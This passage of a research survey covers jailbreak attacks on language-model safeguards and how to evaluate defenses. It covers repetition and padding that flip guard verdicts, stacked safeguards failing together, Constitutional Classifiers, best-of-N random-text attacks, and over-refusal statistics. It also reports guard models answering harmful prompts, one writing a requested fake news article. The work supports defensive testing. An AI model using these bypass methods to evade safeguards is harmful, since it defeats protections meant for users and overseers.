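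Two guard models sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. In one case, the guard wrote the fake news article requested in the prompt.

### Harmless documents and repeated text

A guard's verdict on a request can also change when only the text around it changes. Many chatbots look up documents and add them to the user's request before answering. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, gave five larger guards 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five passages from Wikipedia. The passages changed the verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, and in 24% for the worst guard. On average, 72% of these changes were from right to wrong. A single passage had most of the effect, so She and colleagues doubt that length alone was the cause.

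In *Overflip*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried an even simpler method on nine small guards. They took 100 short harmful prompts and repeated each prompt verbatim until the guard classified it as harmless or they gave up. Four guards never changed their classification. The table shows the other five.

| Guard | Prompts that changed verdict | Average repetitions needed | Average length at the change, in tokens |
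|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 92% | 61 | 4,960 |
| Sentinel | 87% | 131 | 9,424 |
| Sentinel v2 | 39% | 39 | 2,599 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 15% | 46 | 2,753 |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa base | 8% | 85 | 5,376 |

The guard that did worst against repetition reportedly stops more than 85% of traditional jailbreaks. Its 92% failure rate may be somewhat too high, because repetition worked on only 71 of 92 prompts (77%) when He, Lin and colleagues used the same guard in a second experiment.

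The proposed explanation is the way these guards represent word order. A transformer needs information about the distance between tokens, and many small guards learn a separate adjustment for each range of distances, called a bucket. A guard might have one bucket for each distance up to 8 tokens but a single bucket for everything beyond 128. It can then process very long texts, but it can't distinguish a gap of 200 tokens from one of 2,000. According to this account, the guard can't track position among dozens of identical copies, and its attention concentrates on a few structural features of the repeated text instead of the words that reveal the harm.

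They measured this with normalized entropy. If a_i is the share of attention on token i and n is the number of tokens, then

H = −[the sum of a_i × log a_i over all tokens] / log n

H is 1 when attention is spread evenly and 0 when it is all on one token. In ten sample prompts, repetition lowered H from about 0.95 to as little as 0.3 within the first five steps. Adding harmless sentences lowered it more gradually.

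The attention measurements fit the account, but other results don't, so it is not settled why repetition works on some guards. He, Lin and colleagues inferred which guards use buckets from their behavior, not from documentation. They list three bucket-using guards as the most vulnerable, yet one of these, the ProtectAI guard, had the lowest rate of the five. One of the four unaffected guards has the same basic architecture as both versions of Llama Prompt Guard 2. Attention changed most in the first few repetitions, yet the verdicts took an average of 39 to 131 repetitions to change.

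To get harmful help, an attacker also needs the chatbot behind the guard to understand the altered prompt. In the second experiment, He, Lin and colleagues took 92 prompts that the larger Llama Prompt Guard 2 had flagged. They altered the prompts by repeating text, adding harmless sentences or shuffling the words, then sent the versions that got past the guard to two chatbots. The table shows numbers of prompts, and its last two columns count only those that the chatbot also accepted in their original form.

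| Method | Got past the guard | Accepted by GPT-4.1 Mini | Accepted by Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 71 | 41 | 13 |
| Padding | 92 | 28 | 6 |
| Shuffling | 9 | 4 | 0 |

The paper calls these figures success rates, but they are counts. Its main results also give 33 for repetition on Llama, which seems to be a mistake, because in the detailed breakdown 33 is the number of prompts Llama refused both before and after repetition.

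Padding got every prompt past the guard, usually at a much shorter length than repetition needed, but it often confused the chatbot. Of the 63 prompts that GPT-4.1 Mini had accepted in their original form, it still accepted 28 after padding. With repetition, it still accepted 41 of 46. Overall, repetition worked on 45% of the 92 prompts with GPT-4.1 Mini, and padding worked on 30%. A prompt counted as accepted if the chatbot went along with any part of it, so these figures probably overstate the harmful help it gave.

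A developer could cut every input to 512 tokens before screening it. This would stop simple repetition, but an attacker could put the harmful part after the cut. Removing exact repeats might work better, although He, Lin and colleagues did not test it.

In 2023, Nasr and others had already found a different weakness involving repetition. Asking ChatGPT to repeat something could make it release parts of its training data, which other extraction attacks had failed to do. Here the chatbot produced the repeated text and no guard model was involved, but the request was just as easy to write.

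### When safeguards miss the same requests

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. If they miss exactly the same requests, both miss 10%, and the second filter adds nothing. In general, if the filters miss shares p₁ and p₂ and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

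With 10% for each filter, this is 1% plus 9% times ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 lets through 5.5%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, looked for such overlaps among seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, which has weak refusal training. They ran two attacks three times each on the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. One was a genetic search that combined fluent framing sentences and kept the combinations that worked best, trying a median of 720 candidates per request. In the other, a language model reworded the request in response to Vicuna's replies, trying a median of 24 candidates. The table shows the success rates of both attacks and the share of 100 harmless requests that went unanswered, all in percent.

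| Safeguard | Genetic search | Rewording | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 22 | 8 |
| Instruction that encourages refusal | 75 | 7 | 39 |
| Probe on an early layer | 75 | 21 | 15 |
| Check for odd tokens | 74 | 24 | 8 |
| Probe on a middle layer | 73 | 21 | 26 |
| Filter for unlikely text | 72 | 24 | 8 |
| Vote over altered copies | 65 | 19 | 20 |
| Guard model | 3 | 19 | 26 |

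Without safeguards, the genetic search succeeded 74% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 79%. The rate stayed within that range under five of the six safeguards other than the guard model. The middle-layer probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, had blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests as originally written but none of the prompts the search produced. The filter for unlikely text blocked every prompt with a computed suffix and none of the fluent ones, much as a similar filter had in Luo and Han's tests.

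The guard model nearly stopped the genetic search, but rewording still succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth as many candidates. Since rewording succeeded only 22% of the time without any safeguard, the guard seems to have helped very little against it. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because the searches against each safeguard started from the best prompts of the undefended search and so had more tries in total. The instruction that encourages refusal had no effect on the genetic search but worked best of the safeguards against rewording. A developer who tested only with the genetic search would have kept the guard and probably discarded the instruction.

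Under the genetic search, the six other safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 between pairs. Two runs of the attack on the unprotected model also had an average correlation of 0.62, because some requests are easier to get answered with or without a safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no pair of safeguards that failed together detectably more often than this, so the experiment does not show that similarities between the safeguards caused the overlap.

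A developer who assumed the six safeguards fail independently would have greatly overestimated the protection from stacking them. Multiplying the six attack success rates gives about 14%, but when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked all six safeguards together, the search succeeded 57% of the time. The best single safeguard had allowed 65%. Counting only the requests on which all six had failed separately gives 47%, which is also too low. Some safeguards change the prompt or the way the model responds, so they can interfere with each other.

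Adding the guard to the stack cut the attack's success rate to 2%, which is not meaningfully different from the 3% with the guard alone. But the full stack refused 83% of the harmless requests, compared with 26% for the guard alone. The stack's refusals included 23 requests that no safeguard had refused on its own. The stack also refused 398 of a separate set of 400 harmless requests.

The results might differ for a stronger chatbot. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried Llama 2 7B, where the full stack stopped all 300 attempts but refused every harmless request.

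A safeguard can also make a model less safe. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested a defense that rewords each request before the model answers it. The rewording in effect worked as a naive attack, increasing the share of unsafe requests accepted by five of six models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 7.5% to 31.5%.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trained its own guards on cheap variants of harmful requests from the start. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the process:

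1. Developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers of each kind.
3. Other tools translate, paraphrase and otherwise transform these examples, and add known jailbreaks.
4. A language model invents further attacks.
5. Developers train one classifier on requests and another on answers, with harmless text mixed in.

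The answer classifier updates its score after every token, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, and about 183 took an active part. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a dangerous field. The test had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No submission got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

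The most successful submissions relied mainly on innocent-sounding paraphrases and very long answers. Sharma and colleagues argue that these exploited the scoring more than the classifiers, since a long answer can score well without being very useful. Still, paraphrasing was among the best strategies against classifiers trained on paraphrases. The prototype was also impractical because it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

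For the next version, Sharma and colleagues used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and more kinds of transformation. They tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used only methods left out of the training transformations. The guarded model refused more than 95% of these, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and the compute needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. Using more kinds of transformation in training generally improved detection, which suggests that training on varied simple attacks helps against unfamiliar ones.

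The 95% figure may slightly overstate how well the classifiers work. All the attempts targeted the same ten questions about chemical weapons, and Sharma and colleagues had set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible in what appears to be the same collection. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* later reported that a bug bounty on the first-generation system had turned up one universal jailbreak.

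Stacking worked much better here than in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment. On a sample of prompts from the human test, attacks succeeded 14% of the time with only the model's own safety training, 2% with the request classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The second classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that the first missed. It judged the answer rather than the request, so it had different evidence.

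But attackers can exploit that separation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that scatter pieces of a request through harmless text, and others that make the model answer in code words. A classifier that sees only the answer may not be able to interpret the code words, so the new system evaluates the request and answer together. A probe on Claude's activations checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, whose score is then averaged with the probe's.

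The probe and the classifier made less similar errors than two ordinary classifiers did, and together they caught more of about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges than either did alone. Cunningham and colleagues used the same data to choose the weights for averaging the two scores, although equal weights did nearly as well. Averaging also avoids one problem with Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, in which any safeguard could block a request. Adding a second detector doesn't have to increase refusals when the scores are combined and compared with a single threshold.

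In December 2025, the new system would have refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the earlier 0.38%, but their rebuilt version of the previous system refused only 0.073%, so most of that improvement came before the new design. The new design reduced computation much more than it reduced refusals, needing only 3.5% of the extra computation that the rebuilt version did.

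Testers found one serious weakness in the new system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous one. At the old rate, they would have found between three and four on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The new system is probably more robust, but these numbers alone don't establish it.

A weakness counted as serious only if the same strategy got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. This threshold makes sense if the main danger is someone who needs help with every step of making a weapon. But a simple paraphrase that worked on only one question would not have counted, so readers can infer little from the results about how often an ordinary rewording gets a single harmful answer.

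## Evaluation protocols that would catch naive attacks

Many of the failures described so far would have shown up in simple tests that nobody thought to run. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily good results can hide a gap. It tested five defenses against 13 attacks on two open models. Hidden State Guard, a filter that reads a model's internal activations, did best overall. On Mistral 7B, it cut the success rate of eleven attacks by at least 96%. But it cut that of an attack spread over several messages by only 32%, and that of translation by only 20%, from 48% to about 38%. A short safety reminder in the model's standing instructions cut translation's success rate by 78%, but did almost nothing against persuasive rewording.

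Averaged over all 13 attacks, Hidden State Guard's reduction was 88%, which gives no hint of the problem with translation. Five steps would make such gaps harder to miss:

| Step | A failure it would probably have caught |
|---|---|
| 1. State the threat model | Image defenses tested only against tiny pixel changes, although anyone can rotate a photograph |
| 2. Run cheap baselines | R2D2 answering requests in the past tense, and GPT-4 answering them in Zulu |
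| 3. Hold out whole attack families | SeaLLM-v2, which was fairly safe in Vietnamese and Thai but not in Bengali or Swahili |
| 4. Add adaptive and human attacks | MELON and PIGuard, which a fixed template never got past |
| 5. Retest after every change | Fable 5.1, which gave in to persuasion far more often than Fable 5 |

### Running the five steps

The threat model should state what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and how many tries and messages they get. NIST's 2025 classification of attacks supplies terms for much of this. Writing down the threat model can expose a gap before anyone runs a test. For example, if the attacker may send any text, a test plan that only varies a string at the end of each request covers too little.

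The tester should also list the attack families at this point. In February, MLCommons (2026) released a classification that assigns each jailbreak to exactly one category based on how it works, which sets the boundaries between families before testing.

For a language model, the cheap baselines should include:

- the unaltered request, sent many times
- rewordings in several styles, such as the past tense, office prose and verse
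- machine translation into both common and rare languages, and into more than one script
- repeated text, and harmless text added around the request
- random changes to spelling and capitalization

Naive attacks on images would include rotating, cropping, compressing and adding noise. The tester should run each attack with and without the defense. These tests should come first, so that the developer can start repairing a defense that fails before running more elaborate attacks. If the defense passes, the results provide a baseline for comparison with those attacks.

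To hold out a family of attacks, the developer has to keep it out of both the training data and the tuning of the defense. Anthropic did something like this when it tested its classifiers only on jailbreak methods missing from the training transformations. A developer with five families could also train five versions of a defense, leaving out a different family each time. Either way, a family can serve as a held-out test only once, because after the developer has seen the result and repaired the defense, the family belongs with the training attacks.

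Adaptive and human attackers can then work on whatever the simple tests found. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for the safety organization FAR.AI, compared 1,000 random combinations of attack techniques with 500 chosen by experts. The combinations drew on 67 mostly public techniques, including role-play, translation and false claims of authority. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five dangerous fields, such as chemical weapons.

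| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The experts did much better, but mostly by exploiting the same weak points. Across the two vulnerable models and five fields, the success rates of expert attacks and random testing had a rank correlation of 0.93. Random testing was therefore a fairly good guide to where the safeguards were weak, but it didn't show how weak they were.

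Retesting has to cover everything, including attacks that an earlier version resisted. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, they found about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more. A developer who checked only the biological repair would have missed this lack of improvement.

### Which figure to report

Suppose a tester tries five attack families on the same 100 harmful requests, with these invented results:

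| Attack family | Requests broken |
|---|---|
| Computed strings | 2 |
| Tree search | 1 |
| Expert-written template | 3 |
| Translation | 60 |
| Random spelling changes | 4 |

The three elaborate attacks have an average success rate of 2%, and a tester who ran only those would probably call the model safe. The average across all five attacks is 14%, and the worst family succeeds 60% of the time.

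The most important figure is the worst-case ASR, the share of requests that at least one family breaks. It is 60% if translation also worked on every request that the other families broke, and 70% if no two families worked on the same request. If the families succeeded independently, it would be about 64%:

1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.40 × 0.96 ≈ 0.64

The tester already has the results for each request and can count them without relying on any of these assumptions. The report should lead with that count and then list each family's ASR, so the developer can see that translation needs the most work. The average is of little use as a headline figure or as a guide to what needs fixing.

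A model's worst-case score, which counts only the most successful attack on each request, can be far higher than its score against the best single attack. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, ran 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how much they would help an attacker. The best single jailbreak averaged 0.74, while taking the highest-scoring jailbreak for each request gave an average of 0.95.

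The worst-case rate can only rise as a tester adds attack families or tries, even if the model stays the same, so two models' rates are comparable only if both faced the same attacks with the same number of tries. Estimates from only 100 requests are also imprecise. A result of 60 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 69%, and a family that succeeds on none of the 100 could still have a true rate of about 3%.

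### Success over many tries

A success curve plots the ASR against N, the number of tries per request. The best-known curves come from Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They sent each of 159 HarmBench requests up to 10,000 times, with different random changes to spelling and capitalization each time. They also read every answer their automatic judge flagged, to remove false alarms.

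Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful help on 0.6% of the unaltered requests when asked once. With random changes to the requests, the rate rose to 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000. GPT-4o reached 50% after 100 tries, at a total cost of $9, and 89% after 10,000.

Part of this success came from repeating the request, but altering it added a lot. With 500 tries on each of three models, altered requests worked 3.5 to 22 times as often as the same request repeated unchanged. A prompt that had worked once succeeded only about 20% of the time when Hughes and colleagues sent it again.

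They found that the curves roughly followed a power law, where a and b are constants fitted to each model:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

Using only the first 1,000 tries, they predicted the final ASR with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explained why such a law might hold. Each request has its own chance of success per try, and they assumed that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. One of its parameters, α, is small when many requests almost never work. For large numbers of tries, the share of requests that still resist then shrinks as a power of N, so a tester who has measured the ASR at n tries can estimate it at N:

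1 − ASR(N) ≈ (1 − ASR(n)) × (n / N)^α

Suppose two models both have an ASR of 40% after 100 tries. The estimated ASR after 1,000 tries is 76% for a model with α = 0.4, but 52% for one with α = 0.1. Reporting only the ASR at 100 tries would hide this difference. In Feng and colleagues' own tests, predictions from 100 tries to 1,000 were off by 1.66 points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

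A naive attack can overtake a more elaborate one given enough tries. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random text changes did worse than an attack called ADV-LLM when each had one try, but better by the fifteenth. A benchmark that allows only one try would therefore rank the two in the wrong order for an attacker who keeps trying.

*Escaping Alignment* challenges the power law. On five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the exponent drifted as N grew. The paper attributes this to extremely resistant requests being rarer than a beta distribution implies, which makes the share that still resists fall faster and faster. If that is right, a power law fitted to a few tries will underestimate the risk from many tries. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were indeed too low for the models that ended up with the highest success rates. But most of the experiments in *Escaping Alignment* added noise to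 the model's internal representation of the text, which an ordinary user can't do, so its curves may not apply exactly to ordinary users' attacks.

*Depth, Not Breadth* reproduced the random-change attack in 2026 with 100 tries per request. The attack succeeded on 89% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B, 92% on Qwen2.5 7B and 62% on Gemma 2 9B, all without an added defense. The paper then tested SAGE, a defense that tells the model to judge each request before answering it. On Gemma, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual tries and a guard model stopped 95.6%. After 100 tries per request, though, the attack had succeeded on 12 of 100 requests with SAGE and 10 with the guard model.

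The guard's mistakes must have been concentrated on a few requests, since a uniform 4.4% chance of failure per try would have let nearly all of them through at least once. SAGE is also particularly vulnerable to repeated tries because the model's safety judgment is part of the same randomly sampled text as its answer, so each try is another chance for a wrong judgment. A separate classifier with fixed settings gives the same text the same verdict every time.

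Testers should therefore give every family of attacks the same range of tries. Against SAGE on Llama 3.1 8B, disguising the request as a programming task worked 4.7% of the time with a single try, but sending the disguised request 100 times worked on 67% of requests. Using 100 random spelling changes worked on 3%. A tester who tried the disguise only once would have thought SAGE was strong against both attacks.

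A low success rate for repeated attacks may only mean that the tester stopped early. Xu, Hu and colleagues report an 11% success rate for random changes on Llama 3 8B, but the attack averaged only about 28,800 tokens per goal, far too few for thousands of tries.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a much stricter rule, under which an attack succeeds on a request only if every try works. If each try has a 50% chance of working, ten tries give an ASR of 99.9% under the usual rule and 0.1% under the strict one. The strict rule measures how reliable an attack is, but the usual rule is the right one for a defender who worries about a single harmful answer.

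### Harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested 11 defenses and found that one of them, Self-Defend, reduced the share of unsafe requests that Gemma 2 9B accepted from 11% to zero. But the model then refused more than half of the safe requests in XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that contain alarming words.

Even a small rise in over-refusal can affect many people, because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful. If a defense reduces the share of these that get a harmful answer from 60% to 5%, it prevents 550 harmful answers. If it also raises over-refusal from 1% to 3%, it refuses about 20,000 more harmless requests. A developer might accept this trade for weapons questions but probably not for mild rudeness, and needs to know the over-refusal rate as well as the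 ASR to decide.

The test should include several kinds of harmless requests. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found more over-refusal on XSTest than on ordinary user questions, so a test with only ordinary questions would make most defenses look better. The tester should also apply the attacks to harmless requests. If a developer fixes a weakness to past-tense requests, the test needs harmless history questions, and if the weakness was to translated requests, it needs harmless questions in the languages used in the attack. The ICCU filter, for example, refused far more harmless questions in Chinese than in English.

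Work on backdoors has a similar gap. Abad and colleagues criticize defense papers for including too little about what a defense does under harmless conditions, and for almost never reporting its running time or memory use.

### Judging whether an attack worked

An attack can get past a refusal and still produce nothing useful. Souly, Lu and colleagues noticed this when they tried to reproduce Yong and colleagues' 2023 result for GPT-4 in Scots Gaelic and got answers that were generally vacuous or incoherent.

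They designed a judge, StrongREJECT, that scores the usefulness of an answer as well as whether the model refused:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1. A language model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is from 1 to 5, and the formula uses these ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Souly, Lu and colleagues compared this judge, StrongREJECT, and several others with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a rule that looks for refusal phrases scored answers 0.48 higher than people did. It also tended to rank jailbreaks in the wrong order, and its rank correlation with the human ranking was −0.39. StrongREJECT scored answers 0.01 higher than people did, and its rank correlation was 0.85.

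To test whether jailbreaks make answers worse, researchers sent jailbroken requests to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. Since Dolphin would answer anyway, any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak's effect on the model's abilities. The researchers also gave GPT-4o 171 harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at avoiding refusals tended to produce worse answers.

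The choice of judge affects the measured success of both naive and elaborate attacks, but not to the same degree. Nguyen and colleagues used three judges to score eight attacks on three small open models. Translation into rare languages had the highest success rate, 96.0%, under a rule that looks for refusal phrases, and the lowest, 2.7%, under a judge that follows StrongREJECT's instructions. Of 50 answers picked out for one model, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Persuasive rewording, which also takes little effort, had the highest success rate under the StrongREJECT-based judge, at 52.7%.

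The 2.7% is not good evidence that better models are safe, because two of the three models tested, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, are old and probably handle Zulu or Hmong badly.

A judge can also be too strict. One that counts only complete instructions will miss an attacker who collects fragments from several answers. Reporting results at more than one level of strictness avoids having to choose one. For example, *Depth, Not Breadth* counts 24 requests that yielded specific, usable detail among the 67 that the repeated programming disguise broke on Llama 3.1 8B.

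MLCommons recommends checking a judge separately on each attack family, because a judge that does well on average can still misjudge one family. Human raters should therefore look at a sample of answers from every family, including the translated ones.

### What existing protocols require

Security Cube, a framework by Xu, Hu and colleagues, measures attacks, defenses and judges along several dimensions, including cost and how well an attack transfers between models. Its 13 attacks include translation, random changes and persuasion, and including them revealed the weakness of Hidden State Guard. It rates defenses by how much they reduce the attack success rate, what they cost to run and how they affect accuracy on ordinary tasks such as math. Testing accuracy on ordinary tasks could easily fail to detect that a defense refuses harmless but sensitive questions.

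Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open models with 264 harmful requests. They sent each request unaltered and then in versions produced by 12 known jailbreaks, with no follow-up messages. Their main measure is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = safe answers without attack (%) − safe answers under attack (%)

This includes the most basic baseline, the unaltered request. Under attack, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three smaller models averaged a gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak or may fail to understand the altered requests, though the judge could also have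 misgraded the answers. In an earlier release, MLCommons found that none of 39 models matched its safety rating under attack.

The headline gap is an average over attacks, so it can hide a single attack that often works, as in the worked example. If the invented model gave harmful answers to 1% of unaltered requests, its gap would be 13 points, even though translation worked on 60% of requests. Maple and colleagues also report results for each category of attack, which are more useful for finding one family that gets through. They left one attack out of the analysis because their judge could not handle it. They also found that language-model judges tended to call safe answers unsafe.

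FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, which Timm and colleagues define in the same report as their tests, comes closest to requiring simple baseline attacks. Under the standard, developers should make leading models resist combinations of the 67 accessible techniques in requests about weapons and cyberattacks. But a jailbreak counts only if it works on more than 75% of requests in a field. The invented translation attack works on 60% of requests, so it would count only if its successes were concentrated in one field.

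| Protocol | Cheap baselines | Held-out families | Adaptive or human attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Cube | Translation, random changes and persuasion | No separate measure | Automated attacks that learn from the model's replies |
| MLCommons v1.0 | Unaltered requests | Attack list is secret, but all are known kinds | Neither |
| FAR.AI Minimal Standard | Translation, encodings, role-play and others | Techniques are public, wording is new | Experts combine techniques, with no search against the model |

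None of the three guarantees that an attack family is held out, and an outside tester probably can't guarantee it either. Companies seldom publish what they trained on, so only the developer knows which attacks were in a model's training data. Outsiders can use new or secret attacks instead and hope the developer has not thought of them.

Official testers have adopted some of these steps. For example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, included repeated attempts in its agent-hijacking tests.

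### Objections

Once a list of naive attacks is public, developers will train on it, and a low ASR on the list will mean less. This has probably happened already. Timm and colleagues expected exact public prompts to work less well because companies patch widely circulated ones, so they wrote new prompts based on the idea behind each technique. A tester can likewise publish the names of the attack families and generate new examples for every test.

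Training on the public list can do some good, such as when developers respond by teaching their models to refuse harmful requests in 50 languages. The danger is that they fix only the listed examples, which the held-out families are meant to catch. Even if passing the public tests becomes weak evidence of safety, failing them still indicates a serious problem, because the developer could have prepared for them.

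No list will ever be complete. Timm and colleagues estimate that their 67 techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, even with restrictions. Finding no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random combinations suggests that fewer than about 0.3% are universal, but that could still be 300,000. Meeting their standard doesn't guarantee security, as they say themselves, and neither does following the five steps.

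Secret tests reduce the first problem but make results harder to check, because outsiders can't see whether a request was harmful, a translation made sense or the judge was right. MLCommons withholds its attack prompts and code but keeps the evidence so that authorized auditors and trusted researchers can examine it. For its ordinary safety benchmark, it divides more than 24,000 prompts per language into a public practice set and a private test set. Both arrangements require readers to trust the people with access. A tester could publish a digital fingerprint of the secret list before the test and the list itself once it is out of use. Readers could then confirm that nobody had changed the list, although for weapons questions even an old list may be too dangerous to release.

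Testing for naive attacks is also cheap. Trying five families of attacks 20 times each on 100 requests produces 10,000 answers per version of the model. Hughes and colleagues' $9 test allowed up to 15,900 answers. Souly, Lu and colleagues could run and judge a dozen jailbreaks on 313 requests for less than $1 using a small model. Those are 2024 prices, and models that reason at length before answering would cost more. By comparison, computing GCG strings for 100 requests at 20 minutes each takes about 33 hours on a data-center chip.

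Human labor is the expensive part of these evaluations. Souly, Lu and colleagues spent their entire $2,500 labeling budget on human ratings of 1,361 answers, and public contests like the one Nasr and colleagues ran need prize money. A small developer may have to settle for the cheap baselines and a few hours of attacks by its own staff. Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 by random search at about $58, so the model's developer could have afforded to run that search before release.
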